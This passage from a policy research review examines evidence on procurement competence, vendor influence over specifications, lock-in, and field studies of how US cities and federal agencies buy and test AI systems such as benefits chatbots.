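Best and colleagues also studied the effects of a Russia-wide preference for domestic products in auctions for certain goods. When an auction attracted both domestic and foreign-made goods, a winner offering foreign-made goods received only 85 per cent of its bid. Because the list of goods changed over the years and the rule was not always in force, they could compare listed and unlisted goods with and without it.

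On average, the preference for domestic firms had no clear effect on prices. But it lowered prices by 12 per cent for the least effective quarter of officials, compared with 0.7 per cent for the most effective quarter, and some of the most effective officials paid more. Best and colleagues attribute the difference to who decides to bid. Less effective officials deter bidders, for instance by demanding large deposits or leaving little time to prepare a bid. The preference gives domestic firms a better chance of winning, so more of them bid, and the extra competition lowers prices. Effective officials already attract plenty of bidders, so the preference mostly handicaps the strongest bidders.

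This suggests that fixed rules may help weak buyers most. The Russian rule improved their results without requiring any skill from them, and a compulsory clause on testing AI systems might likewise help most in offices that would never have written one. But the Russian rule worked by attracting bidders, whereas a testing clause adds to vendors' costs and may drive some away. The benefit also depended on how effective the individual official was, with no similar pattern for organisations, so the finding is weaker evidence about inexperienced counties than about inexperienced purchasing officers.

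Other evidence favours fewer rules. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on a field experiment with government purchasing officials, concludes that checks before each purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. This is compatible with the Russian finding, because the two concern different kinds of rule. The Russian preference changed bidders' expected earnings and took little of the official's time, whereas getting approval for every purchase takes officials time. An AI clause with a ready-made test would be closer to the Russian rule, while a forty-page risk form that the county must complete before inviting bids would be closer to the checks VoxDev criticises.

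### American services, construction and research

Results are easier to measure for goods with comparable prices. For services and construction, Decarolis and colleagues instead measured delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. They describe their data on VoxEU as all US federal service and construction contracts worth more than $25,000 that agencies awarded from 2010 to 2015. They excluded delays and overruns caused by government requests for extra work.

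The study measured competence with a large annual survey in which federal employees rate the overall quality of their own unit's work. The survey covered 96 bureaus, the sub-units of federal agencies. Comparing agencies directly would misleadingly suggest that competence makes results worse. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence scores, but their contracts had longer delays and larger overruns than those of the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest scores. This is probably because NASA buys things that are harder to deliver.

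Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid office staff, who were likely to be managers, to separate the effect of a bureau's competence from the difficulty of its contracts. Such a death lowered a bureau's competence score by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and it presumably had nothing to do with what the bureau was buying. They estimated the effect of competence by comparing how far the scores fell with how much contract results worsened. An increase in competence of one standard deviation reduced days of delay by 23 per cent and cost overruns by 29 per cent, and it halved the number of renegotiations. If every bureau were as competent as one of NASA's research centres, which is in the top tenth, the government would save about $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

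These effects are about ten times as large as the simple correlations. Decarolis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the hard contracts that competent bureaus take on. But a manager's death could also delay a contract directly, even in an excellent office, because nobody else knows the file. If so, the method overstates the effect of general competence. The method also measures what a bureau loses when a key person dies, and a training course may not produce an equal gain.

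The survey also asked about cooperation, incentives and skills. Cooperation within the office had the clearest link with good results, which fits the work, since lawyers, engineers and budget staff must all contribute to a complex contract. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study uses employee deaths to estimate the effect of competence, and these can't separate the effects of the three factors. The finding also doesn't show that skill is unimportant. Federal bureaus generally have hundreds of employees, so the study compares offices that already have some expertise. In a county with no technical staff, the purchasing officer has no technical colleagues to cooperate with.

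The effect of buyers' technical knowledge is clearer in research contracts. In *The Role of Buyers' Competence*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues review their study of US military research and development, which measured success by patents. They again looked at managers' deaths. Deaths in the six months before the award had the largest effect, with a 1 per cent increase associated with 32 per cent fewer patents per contract. Deaths after the award had a smaller effect, and deaths among staff who were unlikely to be managers had none. The effect was stronger in the Army and Air Force than in the Navy, which relies less on project managers with technical knowledge.

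Of these studies, this one is the closest to buying an AI system, because the buyer cannot fully describe the product in advance. The timing suggests that expertise matters most while the office is working out what it needs and designing the contract. But only about 5 per cent of the research contracts led to any patent, and a patent doesn't show that the government got what it needed.

### What officials try to avoid

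Officials may have the skill to buy well but care about the wrong things. In *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?*, Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2023) asked 933 purchasing officials in Finland and Germany which they preferred in pairs of imaginary tender results. The results varied randomly and independently in price, promised quality, number of bids, the winner's past performance, legal complaints and whether the winner was local, so the choices show how much weight officials gave each feature.

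Officials tried hardest to avoid a winner with a bad record, especially if their own office had dealt with it before. An unexpectedly high price mattered about two-thirds as much. Bad records and high prices put officials off much more than good records and low prices attracted them. They also disliked tenders with very few bids, but cared little about having more than about four. When researchers asked them directly, officials ranked quality first, but in their choices they gave more weight to trust in the supplier.

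Only about one in nine of the roughly 8,500 invited officials completed the survey, though the Finnish respondents were broadly representative of their profession. The choices were hypothetical and measured officials' preferences rather than their ability, and both countries have capable public services. But the experiment suggests that many officials would use vendors' records if they had them and the rules allowed it. Tukiainen and colleagues note that governments often reject policies that allow this because of concerns about transparency and competition.

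*Cost Overrun and Procurement Competence in Sweden* (Spagnolo, 2020) reviews the research and reports that well-designed systems for scoring suppliers' past performance improved quality and workplace safety without raising prices. Badly designed systems can shut out small and new firms. Workplace safety is the only safety outcome in this group of studies. Inspectors can see workplace hazards such as a missing guard rail, whereas an AI supplier may have a clean record only because no earlier customer tested its system.

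### What carries over to AI

Most of these studies measure price, delay, overruns or renegotiation. In the Italian and Russian studies, economists held quality fixed by comparing similar goods. A county that bought a chatbot cheaply, received it on time and never renegotiated the contract would score well on these measures even if the chatbot wrongly turned away many applicants. Spagnolo observes that even in ordinary procurement, governments seldom measure the quality of what they receive.

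Some of the measures could make careful buyers look worse than careless ones. Spagnolo distinguishes harmful renegotiations from useful ones, such as those that follow events that were hard to foresee. When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, a careful county may reopen the contract to add tests, while a careless one will do nothing. Careful counties will also record more errors because they look for them. A future study that ranked offices by the number of AI failures they reported could therefore repeat the NASA problem and rank the best buyers last.

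The prediction that competence matters most where quality is hard to observe remains untested. The Italian results for complex goods and the American results for research suggest it is correct, but the studies use different outcomes and different measures of competence, so their effects are not comparable. In the Russian data, differences between buyers explained 24 per cent of the variation in quality and 39 per cent of the variation in price. This is slight evidence against the prediction, although the goods were simple and the quality index covered only visible problems.

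The Italian evidence on information probably applies best to buying AI, but only for some safety properties. Consip's prices helped other offices because a price for a given laptop means the same thing to every buyer. A published test for data leaks would be as widely useful, unlike a test on one county's housing rules. Central buying of AI would face the same limit.

The American findings about staff probably apply more strongly to small offices. Losing one manager can disrupt a federal bureau with hundreds of employees, so a county where only one person understands the chatbot's test is more vulnerable. When that person leaves, the clause is still in the contract, but there may be nobody left who knows how to run the test. In military research, losing a manager before the contract was awarded did more harm than losing one afterwards. With AI, later departures may do relatively more harm,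 because a county has to keep testing the chatbot for as long as residents use it.

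## Evidence on who writes specifications and how vendors shape them

In US military research, buyers' expertise seemed to matter most before the contract was awarded. Vendors can also talk to officials most freely in that period, at least until the tender opens. If a county wants a benefits chatbot but has nobody who can describe what it needs, it will probably ask the companies that sell chatbots for help.

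### How a vendor can steer a purchase

Vendors can shape a specification most directly by supplying the text. A vendor offers the county a free sample specification, which saves weeks of work. The sample might require five years' experience with state benefits agencies and ready-made links to a particular case-management system. Each requirement sounds sensible, but perhaps only one product meets both.

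A vendor who drafts a specification can also shape it by leaving things out. If its chatbot is weak on local rules, it will leave out any test of them, and an office without technical staff is unlikely to notice. Omissions are probably a greater danger to safety than requirements that rivals cannot meet, because rivals will complain about those requirements but have no reason to complain about a missing test.

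Vendors' advice before the tender influences officials more gradually. If the first vendor they meet talks about response times and the number of languages, even accurately, officials will tend to compare the other products on those features.

A free or cheap pilot makes other vendors relatively more expensive to choose. Suppose a vendor runs its chatbot free for six months and connects it to the county's website and case files. A rival would have to charge for the same work, say $60,000, which puts its bid at a disadvantage. A pilot can still be a good test if the county brings its own questions and sets a pass mark beforehand. Otherwise the county may choose the product its staff are used to.

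A vendor that hires a former official learns how the office scores bids and which wording its lawyers will accept. Officials who hope for such a job have a reason to accommodate vendors. But a former caseworker may help a vendor build a better product, and an office that bans its staff from taking vendor jobs may find it harder to recruit engineers.

Once the chatbot is running, the vendor usually holds the record of questions and answers, which the county needs to find out how often the chatbot was wrong. If the county receives only a monthly summary, the vendor decides what counts as a "resolved" enquiry. At renewal, the vendor can propose targets it knows it already meets, while rivals have to guess how hard the job is and may raise their prices to cover the risk.

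Lock-in weakens the county even when it has good evidence. Let S be the cost of moving to another vendor, including new connections, staff training and fresh tests. Let H be the extra harm the county expects if it keeps the present system for the rest of the contract. A county that weighs costs will leave only if

H > S

If S is $150,000, the county will not leave over a flaw that does $100,000 of harm, even if it can prove a breach. The vendor can work this out too, so a threat to end the contract has little force.

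### Advice that a small buyer needs

Vendors would reply that they know the technology best and that a county that excludes them will write a worse specification. They are often right. A county working alone might set a maximum error rate that no product on the market can meet. Careful vendors would then not bid, leaving only vendors that did not expect anyone to check their error rates.

OECD's *Improving Competitive Practices in Hungary's Public Procurement* suggests that the Hungarian government could set up committees or working groups with business associations, partly to gain technical knowledge. An association represents competing firms, so its advice is less likely to favour one of them. But the whole industry may dislike strict tests. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive has a similar gap. It lets buyers consult a vendor before a tender if they give the other bidders the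 relevant information. This protects rival vendors but does little when every vendor would rather avoid a requirement.

The county can legitimately consult a vendor for facts, such as what error rates are achievable, which records a product can export and what a test would cost. Consultation becomes capture when the vendor's interests determine what the county asks for. To guard against this, the county can show its draft to at least two competitors and ask its own caseworkers to explain the purpose of each requirement. A requirement that only one vendor can meet may still be a good one, because only one product may be safe enough, but the county should be able to explain the reason for it without asking that vendor.

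The claim that vendors know best also holds for only part of a specification. Caseworkers know the benefit rules better than vendors do, and a vendor may know little about a model that another firm built.

### Signs of tailored tenders

According to anticor.world (2026), 59 per cent of businesses in the EU said it was widespread for buyers to write specifications to suit particular companies, as did 57 per cent in countries that are candidates to join the EU. The figures come from a survey that the European Commission lists as Flash Eurobarometer 582. The candidate countries looked much worse on other abuses, such as misuse of negotiated procedures, which 70 per cent of businesses there thought was widespread, compared with 53 per cent in the EU. So businesses do not see tailored specifications as mainly a problem of newer or poorer administrations. These are opinions, though, and a firm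 that loses a tender may blame the specification when its bid was worse.

Fazekas and Skuhrovec estimate that at least 17 per cent of European procurement spending takes place in markets that corruption protects from foreign competition. They attribute this mainly to national authorities that manipulate how fair rules apply to particular tenders. Tailoring a specification is only one way to do that.

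The best evidence on the text of tenders comes from Italian roadworks. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) examined contracts from 2009 to 2015 and checked whether police had investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption-related crimes. It used 12 warning signs of corruption for about 13,000 contracts. For nearly 3,500 contracts, it also used 20 signs taken from the tender documents.

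Some well-known warning signs of corruption turned out to be poor guides. For instance, tenders that invoked urgency were less likely to go to a firm under investigation. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest that corrupt officials avoid methods they know the anti-corruption authority is watching. Restrictions were more often hidden in the details of the scoring rules and in the conditions firms had to meet before they could bid. An office could also require bidders to inspect the worksite and then open it only briefly. In one scandal near Naples, the compulsory visit brought bidders into contact with a particular person at the purchasing office, and a judge considered this contact vital to the scheme.

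Contracts awarded on several criteria carried a higher risk of corruption than those awarded on price alone. This is a problem for a county that wants a safe chatbot, because it can reward safety only by scoring something besides price. It can reduce the risk by basing the safety score on a held-out test, which leaves less room for favouritism than marks for a vendor's written "approach to safety". An earlier version of the study, *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis, 2020), also suggests that more standardised tender documents could reduce corruption, which supports using model clauses.

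In Hungary, a tender's product description seems to predict restricted competition better than its scoring rules do. Fazekas and Katona, in *Hidden barriers to open competition*, trained statistical models on the text of more than 200,000 contracts from 2011 to 2020 to predict which competitive tenders would attract only one bid, a common sign of restricted competition. Including the text improved the predictions, and the product description was the most useful part. Katona, in *Unveiling Corrupt Practices in Public Procurement Across Europe*, reports the same pattern in work on Hungary, Italy and France.

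However, a single bid can have an innocent cause. If only one firm makes a specialised scanner, an honest description of that scanner is also likely to draw a single bid. The Hungarian models adjusted for the general type of product, but such categories can be too broad to rule this out. The Italian measure has a different weakness because it relies on investigations, which do not always lead to convictions.

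None of these studies recorded who wrote the specifications. A bribed official and an honest clerk who copied a vendor's draft could produce the same specification. In offices with few staff, the honest clerk may be more common. Bandiera and colleagues would call the resulting waste passive, because the clerk gains nothing from it. Police records would not reveal it, so research on corruption probably misses much of vendors' influence over inexperienced buyers.

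### When more bidders make the result worse

Inviting more firms to bid is a good remedy for a tailored tender when the specification covers everything the buyer cares about, but it can do harm when the specification has gaps.

US agencies must use a central website to advertise most contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) uses this threshold to study about 86,000 Defense Department contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Offices advertised about 30 per cent of contracts just below the threshold and 50 per cent of those just above it. Carril and colleagues compared the two groups and estimated that advertising brought in roughly 60 per cent more bids and lowered prices by 6 per cent.

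Advertising also raised the likelihood of cost overruns by 7 per cent and of delays by 8 per cent. The regression results suggest that these figures are percentage points. If so, the increases are large, because only about one contract in ten ran over budget.

Most of the damage came from a change in which firms won. Among firms with several contracts, advertising raised the share with overruns by 7.6 percentage points. When Carril and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the increase was 2.2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Offices almost always choose the lowest quote that meets the written requirements, which helps explain the change in winners. An official who invites a few known firms can leave out one that does poor work, but once the contract is open to everyone, that firm can win on price despite weaknesses the specification doesn't cover.

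The harm was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases, such as medical services and housekeeping. Carril and colleagues found no clear increase in overruns or delays for the rest, which included fuel and lumber. They then built a model of bidding to estimate total costs, including overruns. In the model, advertising saved money on simple purchases but lost money on complex ones. Advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would lower average costs by 1.5 per cent, or $104 million a year.

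Research that Carril and colleagues review found a better result in Italy, where a similar rule increased the number of bids and lowered prices without causing more delays. But the Italian auctions rejected very low bids and already averaged about 36 bidders, compared with 3.5 in the American data.

A chatbot for benefit claimants is closer in complexity to medical services than to lumber. If a county copies a thin specification and advertises it widely, it may attract vendors that bid low by skipping work the specification omits. The model assumes that each product's complexity is fixed, but a county can make its chatbot purchase less open-ended by adding a test on the county's own rules. It could then invite more bidders with less risk. The defence contracts lasted only 54 days on average, and overruns are weak evidence about safety. However, Carril and colleagues cite earlier work on large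 IT contracts in which overruns and delays were associated with lower quality ratings.

Even the number of bids can be falsely reassuring. *Targeted Bidders in Government Tenders* (Cappelletti and Giuffrida, 2024) studies set-asides, which are contracts that US agencies reserve for small or disadvantaged firms. "Targeted" here means reserved for a class of firms, not written for one favoured vendor. The study covers federal service and construction contracts from 2008 to 2018. It estimates how likely each contract was to be a set-aside, and uses these estimates to compare reserved contracts with similar open ones.

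Reserved contracts attracted about one more bid than open ones, which averaged 3.6, because the small firms that would not have bid against large ones outnumbered the firms that the rule excluded. Yet small-business set-asides had cost overruns that were 16.2 per cent higher, or about $54,820 per contract, and delays that were 5.2 per cent longer, or about nine days. Cappelletti and Giuffrida suggest that some winners lacked experience and that others made less effort because they expected more reserved work. The comparison is valid only if the records contain everything that led agencies to reserve a contract, which Cappelletti and Giuffrida argue is the case but cannot fully prove.

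Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Heaton found that set-asides did less harm at more capable agencies. The Russian preference for domestic goods showed the opposite pattern, helping the least effective officials most. But the Russian study measured prices for simple goods, where weak officials lacked bidders. Services and construction also require someone to choose a capable firm and supervise it.

### How much freedom to give the buyer

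If wide competition can bring in poor suppliers, an office might do better by choosing whom to invite. Carril and colleagues simulated letting defence officials decide whether to advertise each purchase. This gave the lowest costs for purchases of middling complexity. Compulsory advertising was cheaper for simple purchases, and never advertising was cheaper for the most complex ones, because officials gave too much weight to the initial price and too little to later overruns. A county that has never seen an AI contract go wrong may underestimate later costs even more.

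Giving officials more discretion also helps the firm that already has the work. Italian public works projects above a certain value must go to an open auction, while below it officials can more easily restrict who bids. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (2013), a preliminary draft, compares projects on either side of that limit. Where officials had less discretion, the previous contractor was less likely to win again, but the number of bidders, the winner's discount and the chance that an outside firm won did not change.

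This could mean that officials had found reliable builders or that they had become too close to them. Price cannot show which, because the officials' freedom did not raise it. Cracks in a road may eventually show that a builder was unreliable, but an office buying a chatbot could keep rehiring a vendor it trusts and never learn that the trust was misplaced.

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio warn that rigid rules against corruption may waste more than corruption does. For AI, one compromise is to let a county choose its vendors and wording but require it to test every product it considers. This requirement would barely restrict an expert office, which would test the products anyway.

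### Consultants as authors of requirements

A county that distrusts vendors can hire a consultant to write the specification. The military research doesn't directly support this, because it measured the effect of losing in-house managers. Those managers knew their own office, and an outsider may be a poor substitute.

A consultant adds skill when the county supplies what it already knows. Caseworkers can list the wrong answers that do the most harm, and the consultant can turn that list into a fair test with enough questions. A consultant who has written ten chatbot contracts also spreads the work of learning across ten clients. If the county keeps the questions and grading guide, and its staff have practised using them, it retains some of the skill after the consultant leaves.

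The same consultant replaces the county's own skill if the county hands over the whole purchase, so that the consultant meets the vendors, writes the requirements and scores the bids while county staff sign the papers. The county then depends on both the consultant and the vendor without being able to judge the work of either, so it is not a smart buyer in Kettl's sense. The problem may appear only a year later, when a quarterly test fails and nobody remembers why that pass mark was chosen.

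A consulting firm that writes a county's specification can have a conflict of interest without taking a bribe. It may also install one AI company's products, or hope to run the system after the contract is awarded. It may reuse a specification that a previous client's vendor drafted, especially if it is paid a fixed fee, and the vendor's omissions then spread to counties the vendor has never contacted. A firm paid by the hour has a reason to write a long document.

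The county can ask consultants to disclose their business ties and can bar whoever writes the specification from bidding or working for the winner. A strict bar can discourage firms that understand AI well from writing specifications, because they often earn most of their money by selling or installing it. The county can also have somebody else run the acceptance test, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for separating tasks. A tester with no stake in the specification has more reason to report that it left something out.

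### Lock-in and dependence on foreign suppliers

Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that vendors now set the agenda that governments should set. Sinha's main example is digital identity. Designs that protect privacy could serve governments' purposes, such as legal identity and welfare payments, but many countries instead bought systems that exclude people and make surveillance easier. Sinha blames a small group of suppliers, requests for proposals so narrow that few firms could meet them, and officials who relied on vendors' expertise without questioning the need for the systems. Sinha expects the European Commission's drive to adopt AI to repeat this pattern.

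The outcome alone does not show that vendors caused it. Sinha lists national security among governments' usual aims, so some governments may have wanted the surveillance. Testing whether vendors were responsible would require comparing their proposals with officials' earlier drafts, or comparing similar countries that took advice from different suppliers. Sinha makes an argument about power and does not measure vendors' effect on the outcome.

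*Who controls AI systems once governments adopt them?*, a 2026 opinion piece in Techpoint Africa, describes how dependence builds up after the purchase as data accumulates in the system, staff change their routines to fit it, and public services come to rely on it. A government that clearly sees a risk may then be unable to act on it without disrupting those services. The article cites Microsoft's plan to invest 5.4 billion rand in cloud and AI facilities in South Africa, partly to support government bodies, and an agreement between the African Union Commission and Google. These deals show where governments may become dependent, but they are not evidence that any government has tried to leave a supplier and failed.

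Poorer countries often have few alternatives to buying AI from abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres and that large companies in rich countries can outbid local employers for AI specialists. The paper argues that this forces many countries to use systems built for other places and trained on data that represents them poorly. A ministry in one of these countries may be right to buy from abroad, because building its own system could cost more and work less well. But it has more reason to insist on testing in its own languages, and may find fewer people at home who can do it.

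Lock-in is hard to measure because satisfied customers also renew. In Carril and colleagues' model, defence officials preferred incumbent suppliers even after allowing for prices and overruns. Those were short, one-off contracts, so habit or trust probably explains the preference better than the difficulty of switching does. A stronger test for AI would compare how often offices left a vendor after a price rise or a proven fault, depending on whether they could take their records with them. If offices with portable records left more often, the difference would be a reasonable measure of lock-in.

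FEMA's reuse of an existing contract, which GAO described, led to a narrower kind of dependence. The agency lost the right to require further testing because of terms it had accepted before the AI purchase began, so the vendor did not need to lobby or mislead anyone.

Changing vendors may not end the dependence either, because the new product may run on the same foreign model and cloud service. A ministry that replaces its chatbot vendor can keep its test questions, past results and records of residents' enquiries if the original contract gave it the right to them. It can then at least check whether the replacement is safer.

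## Field studies of officials buying AI

Evidence about buying roads, laptops and winter boots can only suggest how a government office will handle buying AI. Since 2022, researchers and auditors have asked officials directly about buying AI, mostly in the United States. Most of the detail comes from three studies.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers asked them to walk through a typical AI purchase, and also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available. Because officials were reluctant to speak openly to strangers, the researchers recruited through people they already knew, which led them mostly to large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked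 in cities of more than 500,000 people and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000, and smaller offices may well be worse off than those studied.

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions by much bigger buyers: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government. Its auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department. The 13 cases are not a representative sample. GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so the difficulties it found there were those of more experienced buyers.

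Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors tell governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors to answer about a system. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They found the interviewees through the coalition, so the interviewees probably take the subject more seriously than most people do.

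None of these studies measured safety, and none counted a system's wrong answers or compared error rates between careful and careless offices. They are good evidence about why a safety requirement never reaches a contract, but weak evidence about what happens to residents as a result.

### How AI arrives without a tender

The cities' formal process has six steps, including a public request for proposals, scoring and a negotiated contract. In one city, ten employees score each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invite the top three vendors to give a demonstration. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI never goes through this process.

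Much of the AI that cities acquire is too cheap to require a procurement review. Cities let employees buy things below a certain price with a government purchasing card, without involving the procurement department. A procurement director told the researchers that these thresholds are a way to "triage risk" by dollar value. That makes sense for office chairs, where a bad purchase wastes little money, but a cheap AI system can do a great deal of harm. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and an IT director worried that it could pass residents' information to the vendor.

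Universities, foundations and companies have donated AI systems to cities. The data company Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also "piggyback", adopting a contract another government has already negotiated, often without reopening its terms. States do something similar on a large scale. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, analyse a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts. More than four in five came through one cooperative programme, in which a lead state runs the tender and other governments can adopt the result. Most of the governments using these systems therefore did not write the tender, and if the lead state does not require a test, every government that joins lacks one too.

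AI also appears inside software that the office already has, such as the chatbot that came with GSA's building-maintenance software. City employees described AI features that they could not switch off because the vendor had built them deep into software the city needed. GAO says that agencies get new features sooner when vendors take the lead. But without contract terms for the AI, agencies run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide based on the same city interviews, adds that a vendor may use AI to do its own work for the city. A firm hired to summarise residents' comments, for instance, might give the job to a chatbot.

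Nineteen interviews cannot show what share of a city's AI arrives in these ways, and the cities may not know. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues there said it had. However, the practitioners who spoke to the Open Contracting Partnership described several of the same routes. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on systems that flag struggling students, also cites earlier research on low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations that bring AI into public institutions without a review.

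Skipping the tender makes it harder to specify safety properties, but affects verification less. An office that pays $20 a month for a chatbot has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so it cannot set a maximum error rate. But its caseworkers can ask the chatbot a hundred test questions on the first day and cancel the subscription if the answers are bad. In the formal process, city staff had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. Some of the cheapest AI is therefore the easiest to test, as long as someone in the office knows it is being used.

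### Who reviews a purchase

In some of the cities, IT staff had to approve any new software, and employees in every department had to open a ticket before buying it. In others, the review was optional. Adrian (a pseudonym), an IT director, worked in a city that had long let departments such as the police run their own affairs. Adrian's office had little control over purchases below a five-figure sum and often learned of them only afterwards. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations.

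Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff outside the formal purchasing process. Employees who want an AI tool fill in a form, and the reviewers decide how risky it is. Low-risk tools can get approval within a day, which leaves reviewers more time for riskier ones. The review can cover free tools the procurement department would never see, but it works only if employees ask for it. Eslami and colleagues describe some ways to encourage them. One city added a box to its purchasing software for employees to tick if a purchase involved AI. Another surveyed staff anonymously about the tools they were already using before it planned its rules, which avoided making anyone feel accused.

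Even where a review took place, it often did not check whether the system worked. City IT departments usually check that software is secure, easy to use, simple to install and compatible with the city's existing systems. They seldom check its accuracy, because they assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. That assumption does not hold for a chatbot, which can run without technical faults and still give a resident the wrong benefit rule. In many of the cities, this IT review was the only one that applied to AI.

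Cities with privacy offices or surveillance laws asked more questions. A privacy specialist in one of them asked vendors how they had chosen their training data and whether people had consented to its use. Employees of cities without such policies spoke much more favourably about AI for policing and "smart city" projects. So a city's questions about AI depend partly on concerns it already had. Privacy specialists can also miss other problems, such as a benefits chatbot that protects everyone's data but turns away people who qualify.

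### What officials say they cannot judge

Officials in cities without AI standards often did not know what to ask. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Officials learned some of what they needed from sales representatives' demonstrations, but vendors did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, and the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

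Cities that had adopted a list of questions could not interpret the answers. Jennifer, a privacy specialist in a large city, gave the example of asking a vendor for its R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the actual results. Her department could not tell whether the number it received was good. Several officials wanted clear thresholds, but the people who write AI purchasing guidance have deliberately left those to each city. Vendors also tested on their own private data, which made products hard to compare.

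The difference between these two groups of cities fits the idea that specifying and verifying are separate abilities. A city that copies its neighbour's list of questions knows what to ask but still cannot judge the answers. Some of this difficulty comes from asking for the wrong number, though. Few people know what R-squared a benefits system should have, but a benefits manager can judge whether turning away five in every hundred eligible people is acceptable, and can ask the vendor for results in that form.

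Federal officials at Veterans Affairs, which runs a national benefits system, described much the same difficulties to GAO. The department's Automated Decision Support project, which uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, struggled to write criteria for choosing between bids. Project officials said they needed technical experts at the award stage to pick the vendor most able to speed up payments. They also found the department's standard contract language for AI out of date and its standard security terms too weak to protect veterans' information. They were writing better terms themselves and said that government-wide clauses would help.

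At the federal cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed the purchase of a tool for detecting unusual network activity. Officials at all five agencies also had difficulty deciding how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, said that well-defined universal tests do not exist because AI systems vary so much. A county is therefore unlikely to find a ready-made test for its chatbot, but it only needs one that covers its own benefit rules.

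The agreement among all five agencies is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. GAO's auditors first collected the problems that officials at most of the agencies had raised, then verified that each was an issue at all five. Officials asked whether a shortage of experts is a problem will seldom say no. The result shows that the shortage is widespread, but not how serious it is at each agency.

In *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) listed unfamiliarity with the technology among the main obstacles to buying AI. They interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022, before ChatGPT and the rush to buy chatbots. Google Cloud paid for the study, and most of the officials knew more about technology than a typical civil servant.

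The evidence from outside the United States is less detailed. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* reports, from interviews with practitioners, that many agencies were buying ready-made tools without the expertise to check vendors' claims or prices, and that slow approval processes were holding up low-risk projects. Both problems can occur together because a long approval process may not include testing the tool.

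### What vendors write on the form

The FactSheet is an attempt to give every government the same list of questions for vendors, covering a system's purpose, training data, performance and risk management. The coalition keeps a searchable public register of completed forms. Some governments ask for the form early on, and others make it part of their purchasing requirements.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. One vendor of image-recognition software wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed.

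Twenty-one of the forms reported no performance results at all. Most of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The other 18 reported some results, though none described its testing in enough detail for a top score. One vendor, for example, wrote that its office chatbot scored 79.5 per cent on a measure of correct and relevant answers, against a target of 90 per cent. The vendor was more candid than most, but a buyer would still need to know which questions it had used in its testing. The same chatbot might score 95 per cent on easy questions and 60 per cent on those that caseworkers find hard.

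Vendors also used the question about performance to advertise. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. That figure is useful to a busy department, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

Two experts scored each form and discussed their disagreements, but the line between a 1 and a 2 is still a matter of judgment. A low score also reflects only what the vendor wrote on a voluntary, largely public form. The vendor might tell a serious customer more in private, and its product might be good.

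### Why vendors say so little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worry about public-records laws, which let anyone request documents a government holds. One said, "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands." Small firms without legal departments worried most. They see the instructions they give a model and the ways they adapt it as their main advantage over competitors.

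Many vendors also don't know the answers. The form is written for someone who understands the whole system, but for much of today's AI no single company does. A company that builds a permit-checking tool on a model like GPT-4 cannot see the developer's training data and may not know the terms on which the developer obtained it. Several interviewees suggested a standard answer for each widely used model, so that vendors don't each have to explain the same missing information.

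These reasons explain the poor answers about training data better than they explain the missing test results. A vendor can run its tool on two hundred old permit applications and report how many it got wrong without revealing its methods or knowing anything about the underlying model's training. Some vendors have probably never run such a test, and others may have withheld poor results.

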